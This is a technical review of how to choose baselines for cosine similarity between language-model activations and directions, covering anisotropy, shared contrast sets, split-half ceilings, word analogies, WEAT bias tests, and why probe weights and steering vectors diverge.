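Suppose every activation is the sum of a mean vector m, common to all of them, and an individual part that is unrelated from one activation to the next. Two activations are then x = m + u and y = m + w. In many dimensions m, u and w are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of x and y is close to ‖m‖², while the squared length of each is close to ‖m‖² + ‖u‖². The expected cosine is about

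‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖u‖²)

Two unrelated activations can be written as m + u and m + w, where m is the mean activation and u and w are their individual parts. If m has four times the squared length of each individual part, the activations have a cosine of about 4/5, or 0.8. Centring, which subtracts the mean from every activation, leaves u and w, whose cosine is near zero.

High cosines between unrelated activations are common in language models. Ethayarajh (2019) found that the average cosine between randomly chosen activations of BERT and GPT-2 came close to 1, and concluded that the activations lie in a narrow cone, an unevenness usually called anisotropy. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) recounts an objection from Rudman and colleagues, who showed that the average cosine depends on how far the mean is from the origin and not on the shape of the cloud of points around the mean. The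 arithmetic supports this, because for vectors scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is the squared length of their mean.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the mean cosine and the spread of the variance in 21 models. These are six of them:

| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Principal components that hold 98% of the variance |
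|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same mean cosine, but centring would affect them very differently. In OPT-6.7B, it should leave unrelated activations close to perpendicular. In Qwen3-8B, two components hold 98% of the variance, so the participation ratio is at most about 2.1, and the formula predicts a standard deviation of at least 0.69 for the cosine after centring. But a few extremely long activations could also produce such a low ratio, and most pairs would then have smaller cosines than the formula predicts. It is therefore safer to sample pairs of actual activations and measure their cosines.

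The average cosine varies with the model, the layer and the kind of vector. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports mean cosines of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 for three code models, each at the layer where the mean was lowest. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the final activations of different prompts had an average cosine of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in Llama models the average rises sharply at the second layer, then falls, stays fairly level through the middle layers and rises towards the end.

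*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports the most extreme case. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, compresses the text it has read into a running state. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects such as cats and quantum mechanics, the final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999, while the averaged outputs had a mean of 0.453. Whether a cosine of 0.9 is high or low for Mamba therefore depends on which of these vectors are being compared.

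### Dominating dimensions and word frequency

A few very large entries can dominate the dot product and so determine the cosine. Holmström and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) and Ethayarajh for the finding that a few dimensions hold much of the variance in language models' activations.

If 999 entries of a 1,000-entry vector have a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining entry is 100 in every vector, unrelated vectors have a cosine of about 0.91. Centring removes this effect because the large entry never varies. If the entry is instead 100 in half of the vectors and −100 in the other half, its mean is near zero and centring changes nothing. Unrelated vectors then have a cosine of about 0.91 when the entry has the same sign in both, and about −0.91 when it doesn't. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation would remove the effect.

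The right baseline can also differ from word to word. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the shared word in each pair. Words that occurred more often in BERT's training data tended to have lower cosines. Frequency accounted for 13% of the variation in cosine among pairs with the same meaning and 14% among the others, and the effect remained after they controlled for the number of meanings a word has. They also classified pairs as having the same meaning if the cosine exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the dataset's training examples. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people had judged 54% to have the same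 meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold.

A likely reason is that the vectors of frequent words are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences and measured the smallest sphere that contained all ten vectors. Its radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A simple correction doesn't solve the problem, because adding frequency to the cosine when predicting human similarity ratings in a second dataset raised the explained variation only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Comparing words with others of similar frequency is better. These results are for BERT, which is much older and smaller than current models.

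Text length can have a similar effect. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, the similarity between a programming language and English closely followed the average length of the code samples, with rank correlations of up to 0.96.

### Two directions with one contrast set

Difference-in-means directions avoid the problem of a common mean, because the mean cancels in the subtraction, but they have a different problem when researchers use the same neutral examples for every property. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes directions that compare a property with its opposite, such as positive and negative sentiment, from directions that compare it with its absence, such as positive sentiment and text without sentiment. Researchers can easily reuse the same neutral examples when the contrast is absence.

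Let a and b be the mean activations for two properties and c the mean for the shared contrast set, all measured from a common centre. Suppose the three are unrelated, so that their dot products with one another are zero on average, and have the same length s. Then

(a − c) · (b − c) = a · b − a · c − c · b + c · c ≈ s²

‖a − c‖² ≈ ‖b − c‖² ≈ 2s²

and the expected cosine is s²/2s² = 0.5. Put geometrically, three unrelated points at equal distances from the centre form a triangle with equal sides, and the angle at each corner is 60 degrees. Both directions contain −c, and this shared component is half of each one's squared length.

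If the lengths of the three means differ, the expected cosine is

‖c‖² / √((‖a‖² + ‖c‖²)(‖b‖² + ‖c‖²))

A contrast set close to the centre gives a cosine similarity near 0. An unusual contrast set, such as neutral prompts in a different format from all the others, can push it towards 1. Centring the activations first makes no difference, because it subtracts the same vector from a, b and c. Splitting the contrast examples into two groups, one for each direction, removes only the shared sampling error. Removing the shared mean as well requires a different kind of contrast for each property, such as its opposite.

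Directions built from lists of words can share components too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built two directions in Gemma 2 2B from the unembedding vectors of chosen tokens, one meant to detect that the model was unsure and the other to make it refuse. They compared the directions' cosine of 0.12 with 1/√2304, or about 0.02, and called the cosine a weak but real signal that recurs in four models, with values from 0.12 to 0.20.

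The two token lists overlap, however. The detection direction is the average of five tokens minus the average of five others, and the refusal direction is the average of four minus the average of four others. "I" has a positive weight in both, "The" has a negative weight in both, and "It" has opposite signs. Even if the vectors of different tokens were completely unrelated and equally long, the expected cosine would be

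(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

The same lists would give 0.11 in every model, so overlap can explain nearly all of the 0.12 and much of its consistency, but not a value of 0.20.

### Noise and the ceiling

The highest cosine one can expect also needs a baseline. A difference-in-means direction is an estimate from a limited number of examples, and two estimates of exactly the same direction have a cosine below 1. Write δ for the true difference and e for the error, which has a different random value each time. In many dimensions the errors are nearly perpendicular to δ and to each other, so the expected cosine between two estimates is

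r ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + ‖e‖²)

With n examples on each side of the comparison, ‖e‖² is about 2T/n, where T is the variance of the activations within one set, summed over all entries. If T is 50 times ‖δ‖², then 100 examples per side give a cosine of 0.5 and 1,000 give 0.91. The number of examples needed differs between behaviours because the differences between paired examples agree in direction more closely for some behaviours than for others (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

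Researchers can measure r by splitting the examples into two halves, computing a direction from each half and taking the cosine between them. If two directions have split-half cosines r₁ and r₂ and a true cosine of c, the expected cosine between estimates of them, each computed from half the examples, is c√(r₁r₂). If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5, a measured cosine of 0.5 could mean that the true directions are identical. Dividing the measured cosine by √(r₁r₂) gives an estimate of c, but the estimate is unstable when r₁ or r₂ is small. A direction computed from all the examples is less noisy, and the expected cosine between two such directions, computed from separate sets of that size, is 2r/(1 + r).

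Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, used a split of this kind on Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time. He built directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech, each from recordings of ten speakers and each against the same neutral recordings, then compared directions from one half of the speakers with directions from the other half. The angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. For the happy direction, the values were 0.60 and 0.59. A cosine of 0.60 is far above 1/√4096 (about 0.016), but it is more informative to compare it with the ceiling of 0.65, which shows that angry speech was almost as close to surprised speech as to angry speech from other people.

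The shared neutral set could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. It would raise the cosine of every pair, and the sad direction's cosine with its closest neighbour was 0.58 below its cosine with itself. Cosines between emotions were higher when both directions came from all ten speakers, and Kuli attributes about a third of the apparent similarity to the shared voices. Some of that difference may instead come from noise, because each half has fewer recordings than the full set.

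The ceiling depends on how the data are split. If a researcher generates 500 prompts from five templates and divides them at random, both halves contain the same templates, so the split-half cosine will overestimate the ceiling for prompts written in another way. Splitting by template, as Kuli split by speaker, gives a ceiling for new templates.

For steering vectors found by training, the highest cosine to expect can be low for reasons other than sampling. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors for the same task from different random seeds and found low cosines between them. A low cosine between one of these vectors and a difference-in-means vector is therefore not evidence that the two do different things.

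### Centring, whitening and removing components

Centring assumes that the mean is irrelevant to the claim and that the sample represents the right population. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied a model that produces both text and images. At its middle layers, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if both came from text or both from images, and 0.65 if one came from each. Subtracting one overall mean leaves a component common to all the text and another common to all the images. After this centring, the average activation for happy images was still over ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences.

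The happy-minus-sad directions from text and from images had a cosine of 0.47. Centring the vectors cannot change this figure, because any part the happy and sad vectors share cancels in the subtraction. Zeng and colleagues compare it with a range of ±0.03 for random directions. A stricter comparison would be the cosine between the text direction for one concept and the image direction for a different concept.

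Centring a small number of vectors, by subtracting their mean from each, creates negative cosines. The centred vectors must add up to zero, so if the k original vectors were unrelated and equally long, the cosines after centring average about −1/(k − 1). That is −0.33 for four vectors and −1 for two. With 171 emotion vectors the effect is negligible.

Whitening, the rescaling behind the causal inner product, gives every axis the same variance, so 1/√d becomes a good baseline again. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) whitened word embeddings with 300 entries, scaled them to length 1 and multiplied the matching entries of 10,000 random pairs. The products had a variance of 1/89,918, very close to the theoretical value of 1/300². The cosine of a random pair is the sum of 300 such products and has a standard deviation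 of 0.058, so the paper's cosine of 0.485 for "ultraviolet" and "light" is far above chance.

Whitening gives every axis the same variance, so it magnifies low-variance axes, including those that contain only noise. It also needs many more samples than dimensions. If we whiten 100 activations of 4,096 entries using variances estimated from those 100 alone, every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/99, whatever the texts were about.

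A third option is to remove the few principal components with the most variance, on the assumption that they contain nothing relevant. Holmström and colleagues found some support for this assumption in Qwen3-8B, where removing the top two components left the activations much more evenly spread and kept most of the information about a text's language.

Kuli's results show the risk of doing this routinely. When he removed the main direction shared by his four emotion vectors, the cosine between angry and happy went from 0.69 to −0.56. This does not mean that anger and happiness are opposites, because what remains of the vectors must sum to zero when each remainder is weighted by its original vector's component along the removed direction. If three of the four vectors have equal components along that direction and the fourth has almost none, the cosines among those three must average about −0.5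 after the removal, even if their remaining parts were unrelated before.

The removed direction also affected the model's behaviour. Kuli steered Moshi with the angry vector and had a classifier score how angry the speech sounded. Speech steered with the full vector reached 26% of the score of real angry speech. Removing half of the shared part from the vector raised this to 40%, but removing all of it lowered the score to 2%.

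### Choosing the baseline

1. Decide which pairs count as unrelated for the claim. If the claim is that fear and surprise are especially close, the baseline is other pairs of emotions. If it is only that emotions share something, the baseline is pairs of an emotion and an arbitrary concept. Directions drawn at random are useful as controls when steering a model, but they rarely match either claim.

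2. Compute a few hundred unrelated pairs by the same method as the real one. They should have the same layer, token positions, number of examples, contrast set and processing, and similar text lengths and word frequencies. The share of these cosines that reach the observed one then estimates how often chance would produce it.

3. If there are too few unrelated concepts, shuffle the labels and recompute the directions. With a shared contrast set, shuffle the examples of both properties and the contrast together, which keeps the expected cosine at 0.5. Shuffled directions contain only sampling error, so they can show that a similarity is not an accident of sampling but not that two concepts are closer than most.

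4. Measure the split-half cosine of each direction, with a split that matches the claim. If unrelated pairs average 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.6, the cosine can hardly separate related from unrelated concepts, and more examples or a different contrast set will help more than a finer statistical test.

5. Allow for the number of comparisons. A set of 171 vectors has 14,535 pairs, and even if all were unrelated, the highest cosine would probably be almost four standard deviations above the average.

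6. Check the result against the formulas. If unrelated pairs average well above zero without a common mean or a shared contrast set, the vectors probably have some other component in common, such as a prompt template, and it is worth finding before interpreting any of the cosines.

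## Word analogies and bias tests as early cases

In the 2010s, researchers took arithmetic on word vectors as evidence that embeddings encode relations such as gender as constant offsets. They also took cosines between word vectors as evidence of social bias in the systems that use the embeddings. Later checks supported much narrower versions of both conclusions.

### Solving analogies with a cosine search

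In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues proposed solving analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", their method computes king − man + woman and looks for the nearest word, which should be "queen". In general, for "a is to a* as b is to …", the answer is the word x that maximizes

cos(x, b + a* − a)

The length of b + a* − a is the same for every candidate x. If all word vectors have length 1, the search is therefore equivalent to maximizing

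cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a)

as Levy and Goldberg pointed out in 2014. A word can win simply by being very similar to b.

Mikolov's group wrote 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories, including capitals and plurals. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, put typical scores at 40 to 75%. A random guess from the vocabulary would almost never be right. Many researchers took such scores as evidence for constant offsets.

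The word most similar to b is b itself, so most implementations exclude a, a* and b from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the search without this exclusion. It returned b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

When the search excludes the input words, it can return the correct answer even if the offset contributes nothing. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, a and a* have a cosine of 0.8, and the offset a* − a is perpendicular to both b and the correct answer b*. If b* has a cosine of 0.8 with b, its cosine with b + a* − a is 0.68. The corresponding value is 0.85 for b itself, and 0.42 for a word that has a cosine of 0.5 with b and is also perpendicular to the offset. Once we exclude b, the search returns b* because b* was already closer to b than the other word was.

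Linzen therefore compared the offset method with two simpler ones. One returns the nearest neighbour of b and ignores both a and a*. The other ignores only a and returns the word closest to b + a*. He used three embeddings that differ in how many words on either side of a word count as its context during training:

| Context on each side | Offset method | Closest to b + a* | Nearest neighbour of b |
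|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The embedding with the narrowest context offers the best evidence of consistent offsets. Its score on the offset method is the lowest of the embeddings, but it exceeds that embedding's scores on the simpler methods by the largest margin.

Accuracy also varies widely between categories, which the averages don't show. In the embedding with five words of context, the nearest neighbour of b was the correct answer for 70% of plural analogies, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the correct answer for 45%. A high score on plurals may therefore show only that plurals are close to their singulars, as "bananas" is to "banana".

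Another check is to reverse the questions. If capitals and countries differ by a constant offset, going from Greece to Athens should be as easy as going from Athens to Greece. But when Linzen reversed the direction for common capitals, accuracy fell from 90% to 53%. Across categories, the change in the offset method's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method, which doesn't use the offset.

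The offset does contribute something, because the offset method beat the simpler methods in every category. But Rogers and colleagues used a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations, and found that the method's accuracy fell as the correct answer got further from b. Accuracy was about seven times as high for inflected forms, such as "student" and "students", as for derived words, such as "mad" and "madness".

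They also found that the offset varies between pairs with the same relation. To get from "marry" to "remarry", they tried the offsets of ten other verb pairs, such as "tell" and "retell". Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer, while the other nine gave words such as "marries", "marrying" and "fiancée".

A method that trains a classifier on examples of the target class, such as words for women, did much better than the offset. It also did about equally well whether or not the input words were possible answers. Embeddings therefore contain information about these relations that a single offset does not capture. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared offsets with people's judgements of how similar two relations are, and likewise found that offsets fit some relations better than others.

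### Analogies as evidence of bias

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues used analogies like the one in their title to show that embeddings contain gender stereotypes. Excluding input words from the answers matters even more here. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) that the unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to …" is arguably "doctor", which the standard code cannot return.

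They changed the code so that the search could return input words, then repeated some well-known queries on embeddings trained on Google News. The answer to "He is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "doctor". The answer to "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to …", the query in the title of Bolukbasi's paper, changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". On Mikolov's test questions, allowing input words lowered accuracy from 74% to 21%, mostly because the search returned the second input word (b).

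The answer "doctor" is not evidence that the embedding is unbiased either, because a search that allows input words tends to return b whatever the analogy. Whether or not the search excludes input words, its answer depends too much on the search rules to measure bias.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used their own formula to look for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". It cannot pair "doctor" with "doctor", because the difference would be zero, which has no direction. Its answer also depends on vocabulary size. For "doctor", Nissim and colleagues got "nurse" with the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000.

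Researchers can also introduce bias by choosing which answers to report. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Manzini and colleagues accidentally swapped the groups in a query about race. They found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", but reported it with the groups reversed, as evidence of bias against Black people. Nissim and colleagues, who confirmed the mistake with them, agree that embeddings contain human biases, but an analogy is poor evidence of bias when the scoring procedure, or the choice among many answers, can produce the stereotype.

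### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) compared average cosines instead of searching for a single best word. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as mathematical and artistic terms, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female terms. The association of a target word w is

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over b in B)

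The test statistic is the sum of s(w) over X minus the sum over Y, and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

If all word vectors have length 1, the numerator of d is the dot product of two difference-in-means directions, one from Y to X and the other from B to A. WEAT therefore avoids the problem of a common mean, though word frequency can still affect its results.

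A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce so large a statistic. It pools the words in X and Y, splits them into two sets of the original size in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic exceeds the original one. With eight mathematical and eight artistic words, there are 12,870 splits. A low p-value is evidence only that the association exceeds chance for these words.

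The effect size does not show how large the differences in cosine are. Suppose the two words in X have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the two in Y have −0.04 and −0.08. The means differ by 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.073, so d is about 1.9. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.9.

Caliskan and colleagues designed the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to show that embeddings reproduce human associations that psychologists had measured with the Implicit Association Test. Others later treated WEAT scores as predictions of how biased an application would be, which is a much stronger claim.

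### Removing a gender direction

Researchers also tried to reduce bias by changing the geometry. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction g from the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". They then removed that direction from words that should be neutral, a step known as debiasing by projection. If g has length 1, the new vector is

w′ = w − (w · g)g

The cosine between w′ and g is zero by construction, so it cannot be evidence that the method worked. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two debiasing methods and found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. Words with the same stereotype remained clustered.

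For example, suppose the first entry of each vector is its component along the gender direction, with "nurse" at (−0.5, 1), "receptionist" at (−0.4, 0.9) and "captain" at (0.5, −1). Projecting out the gender direction sets the first entries to zero and leaves (0, 1), (0, 0.9) and (0, −1). "Nurse" and "receptionist" still point the same way and "captain" the opposite way, so a classifier could separate them as easily as before. Vectors can therefore be perpendicular to one gender direction and still contain information about gender.

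### Comparing embedding bias with application bias

Most work on debiasing embeddings assumed that a lower bias score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this, so in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* they measured bias in both embeddings and applications. Ong and colleagues later took a similar approach to steering vectors and side effects.

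They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText. To make the embeddings more or less biased, they removed some of the stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or moved word vectors closer together or further apart after training. For each embedding, they computed the WEAT effect size, trained an application that used the embedding, and measured how the application's performance differed between groups. The study covered hundreds of trained models.

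The English applications were hate speech detection and coreference resolution, which includes deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The coreference test was WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the correct answer either fits or contradicts a stereotype about occupations. A biased system does better on the sentences that fit the stereotype. The only Spanish application was hate speech detection, with separate measures of bias concerning women and migrants.

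No correlation between WEAT and application bias held across all conditions. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec embeddings but not significant with fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, the pooled data showed no relationship. Recall, the share of hateful tweets a detector finds, had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when the researchers had moved the vectors after training, and a moderate negative one when they had changed the training text. In Spanish there were no positive correlations overall. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise testing applications directly and not using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

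Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures often concerned different biases. One of the WEAT lists compares mathematics with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations. They took the words for WEAT from each application's own test data and generated 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias. The rank correlations between WEAT and application bias were as follows:

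| Application bias | Word lists for WEAT | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, coreference (WinoBias) | Taken from WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Gender, coreference (WinoBias) | Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Gender and race, hate speech | Taken from the hate speech data | −0.23 to 0.33 |

WEAT can therefore predict behaviour when the test and the application involve the same words in much the same relation. In WinoBias, the system links a pronoun to an occupation, and the matched WEAT compares the vectors of those pronouns and occupations. WEAT correlates weakly with hate speech detection, possibly because a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful, as Katô and Miyao suggest.

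The difference in correlation between the word lists may partly reflect which vectors Katô and Miyao changed, and not only which bias WEAT measured. They used expanded versions of the same lists to make the embeddings more or less biased. With the WinoBias lists, they changed the vectors of the words that the application would be tested on, whereas with the standard lists they mostly changed the vectors of other words.

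Even the high correlations do not justify replacing the application test with WEAT, because the coreference system still did better on stereotypical sentences when WEAT was zero. The difference was about 0.1 in F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Studies of language models, whose vectors depend on context, also found that agreement varied with the data and the measure. Orgad and colleagues found a strong correlation between a measure of gender information in a model's representations and bias in its behaviour. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the analysis but measured the representations on a different dataset from the behaviour, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

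*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several bias scores with the behaviour of five language models on BiasInBios, a dataset for predicting people's occupations from their biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias on this task, while CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences, correlated less. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

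*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews this literature and notes that different bias scores for the same model can disagree, and that a score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

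## Directions that detect a property and directions that control it

The gap between bias scores and application bias has a counterpart inside a single language model. A linear probe can detect a property almost perfectly even if adding its weights to the activations barely changes the model's behaviour. A vector that does change the behaviour can be nearly perpendicular to the probe, even when neither vector is wrong.

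### Why the best probe points away from the difference in means

Let δ be the difference-in-means direction for a property, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among examples that all have the property or all lack it. For simplicity, assume that Σ is the same for both classes. The average scores that a probe with weights w gives the two classes differ by w · δ, and its scores within each class have a variance of wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the gap large relative to the variance, so it maximizes

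(w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns this into (u · Σ^(−1/2)δ)² / ‖u‖², which is largest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)δ. The best weights are therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

The inverse of the covariance Σ reduces the weight of axes along which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that if both classes follow normal distributions with covariance Σ, no other score ranks the examples better.

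Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with within-class variances of 1 and 100, and δ is (1, 10). Each entry separates the classes by exactly one standard deviation, so the two are equally informative. The weights are (1/1, 10/100) = (1, 0.1), and their cosine with δ is

(1 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) / (√1.01 × √101) ≈ 0.20

The angle between the two vectors is about 79 degrees, although both come from the same data and concern the same property. The probe is also the better detector. Assuming normal distributions, a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it 84% of the time using the probe, and 76% of the time using δ as the weights. These percentages correspond to AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

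The same probe can be a poor steering vector. Adding (1.98, 0.198) to an activation moves it along the probe's direction and raises the score by 2, the average gap between the classes. But this moves the second entry by only 2% of the difference between the two means. If the rest of the network relies on the second entry, the model will behave almost as before, even though the probe now classifies the activation differently.

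It is possible to get from the weights back to δ. Let Σ_h be the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled. For classes of equal size it is Σ + ¼δδᵀ, so

Σ_h(Σ⁻¹δ) = (1 + ¼ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

In the example, the result is (1.5, 15), which points along δ. Sadeghi and Becker credit this relation to Haufe and colleagues, who published it in 2014 for analysing brain recordings. The weights are a filter, which extracts the property from an activation. Multiplying them by Σ_h gives a pattern, which describes how activations change when the property changes. Steering vectors are changes in activations, so they are comparable to patterns.

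With exact means and covariances, the cosine between the best weights and δ is always positive, but it can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest. For κ = 100 the minimum is 0.20, so the example is the worst case for that κ. For κ = 10,000 the minimum is 0.02.

A probe can even give its largest weight to an entry whose mean is the same in both classes. Suppose the first entry contains the property plus some noise, and the second contains one tenth of the same noise and nothing else. Subtracting ten times the second entry from the first cancels the noise, so the weights (1, −10) detect the property perfectly. But the difference between the class means, δ, is (1, 0), and its cosine with the weights is only 0.10. Steering with these weights would mostly change the second entry, which is unrelated to the property.

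The derivation uses only the distribution of activations, but steering also depends on the Jacobian, so the derivation doesn't prove that δ is the best steering vector. If the output in the first example depends only on the first entry, the probe's direction is ten times as effective as δ at equal length, and the reverse is true if the output depends only on the second entry.

### Which direction steers best

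Researchers usually have fewer examples than an activation has entries, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker added a multiple of the identity matrix I to it:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

As λ grows, the direction turns from a classifier towards δ. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. They tested 13 values of λ, as well as δ itself, in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one, and for sentiment, the log-odds of positive words over negative ones.

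Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A direction that disrupts all of the model's predictions may also shift the behaviour of interest without being specific to it. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured this change by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero when the two are identical. This comparison is fairer than one at equal length, but a vector that has little effect on neutral text could still disrupt the model's predictions on the task prompts.

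In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best at a smaller λ than steering did. The best probes were at τ or 3τ and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. When the comparison was repeated at ten depths in each model, detection again worked best at the smaller λ in 59 of 60 cases.

If only the part of a vector that lies along δ affects the behaviour, a cosine should predict how well each direction steers:

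effect of w_λ / effect of δ ≈ (a_λ / a_δ) × cos(w_λ, δ)

Here a_λ and a_δ are the strengths at which w_λ and δ cause the same change on neutral text. At λ = τ, the cosine between w_λ and δ was between 0.25 and 0.46, and w_λ could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as δ. The table gives predicted and measured effects as multiples of the effect of δ.

| Concept and model | Predicted at τ | Measured at τ | Predicted at 100τ | Measured at 100τ |
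|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma 3 12B | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Across the 14 directions, the correlation between predictions and measurements ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. This is a narrow success for cosine similarity, because the formula starts from the measured effect of δ, and the directions change so gradually that almost any quantity that rises with λ would correlate with the effect. Predicting the individual values is a harder test, and the formula does badly at it on Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's δ that neither detects nor steers. Such a component lowers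 every other direction's cosine with δ without making those directions less effective.

The results also depended on which text the vectors came from. In the main sentiment experiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence. In that setup, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than δ. When both vectors came from the steering prompt, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The sentiment direction at λ = τ, which had steered 76 to 100% as well as δ, then steered only 22 to 54% as well. With matched texts for truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at τ steered 30% better than δ, mainly because δ had become much weaker. The best λ for detection was still smaller than the best λ for steering in all six combinations.

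One of Sadeghi and Becker's results shows that two directions can have a negative cosine and still shift a model's behaviour the same way. They built a third direction in each model from trivia questions that the model had failed to answer correctly in six attempts, minus those it had answered correctly at least once. Steering along it made the models say "I don't know" more often. They also carried Qwen's direction over to Gemma with a linear map fitted on neutral text, and the carried direction had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own. On questions that Gemma had been answering wrongly and inconsistently, the carried direction raised abstentions by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker did not test the carried direction with its sign reversed, so it is unclear how much of the 7-point increase depends on which way it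 points.

### Properties of the question and properties of the answer

A probe and a steering vector can also differ because they come from different contrasts. Galeone and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about things that do. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things, but from layer 5 onwards a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, even on held-out questions.

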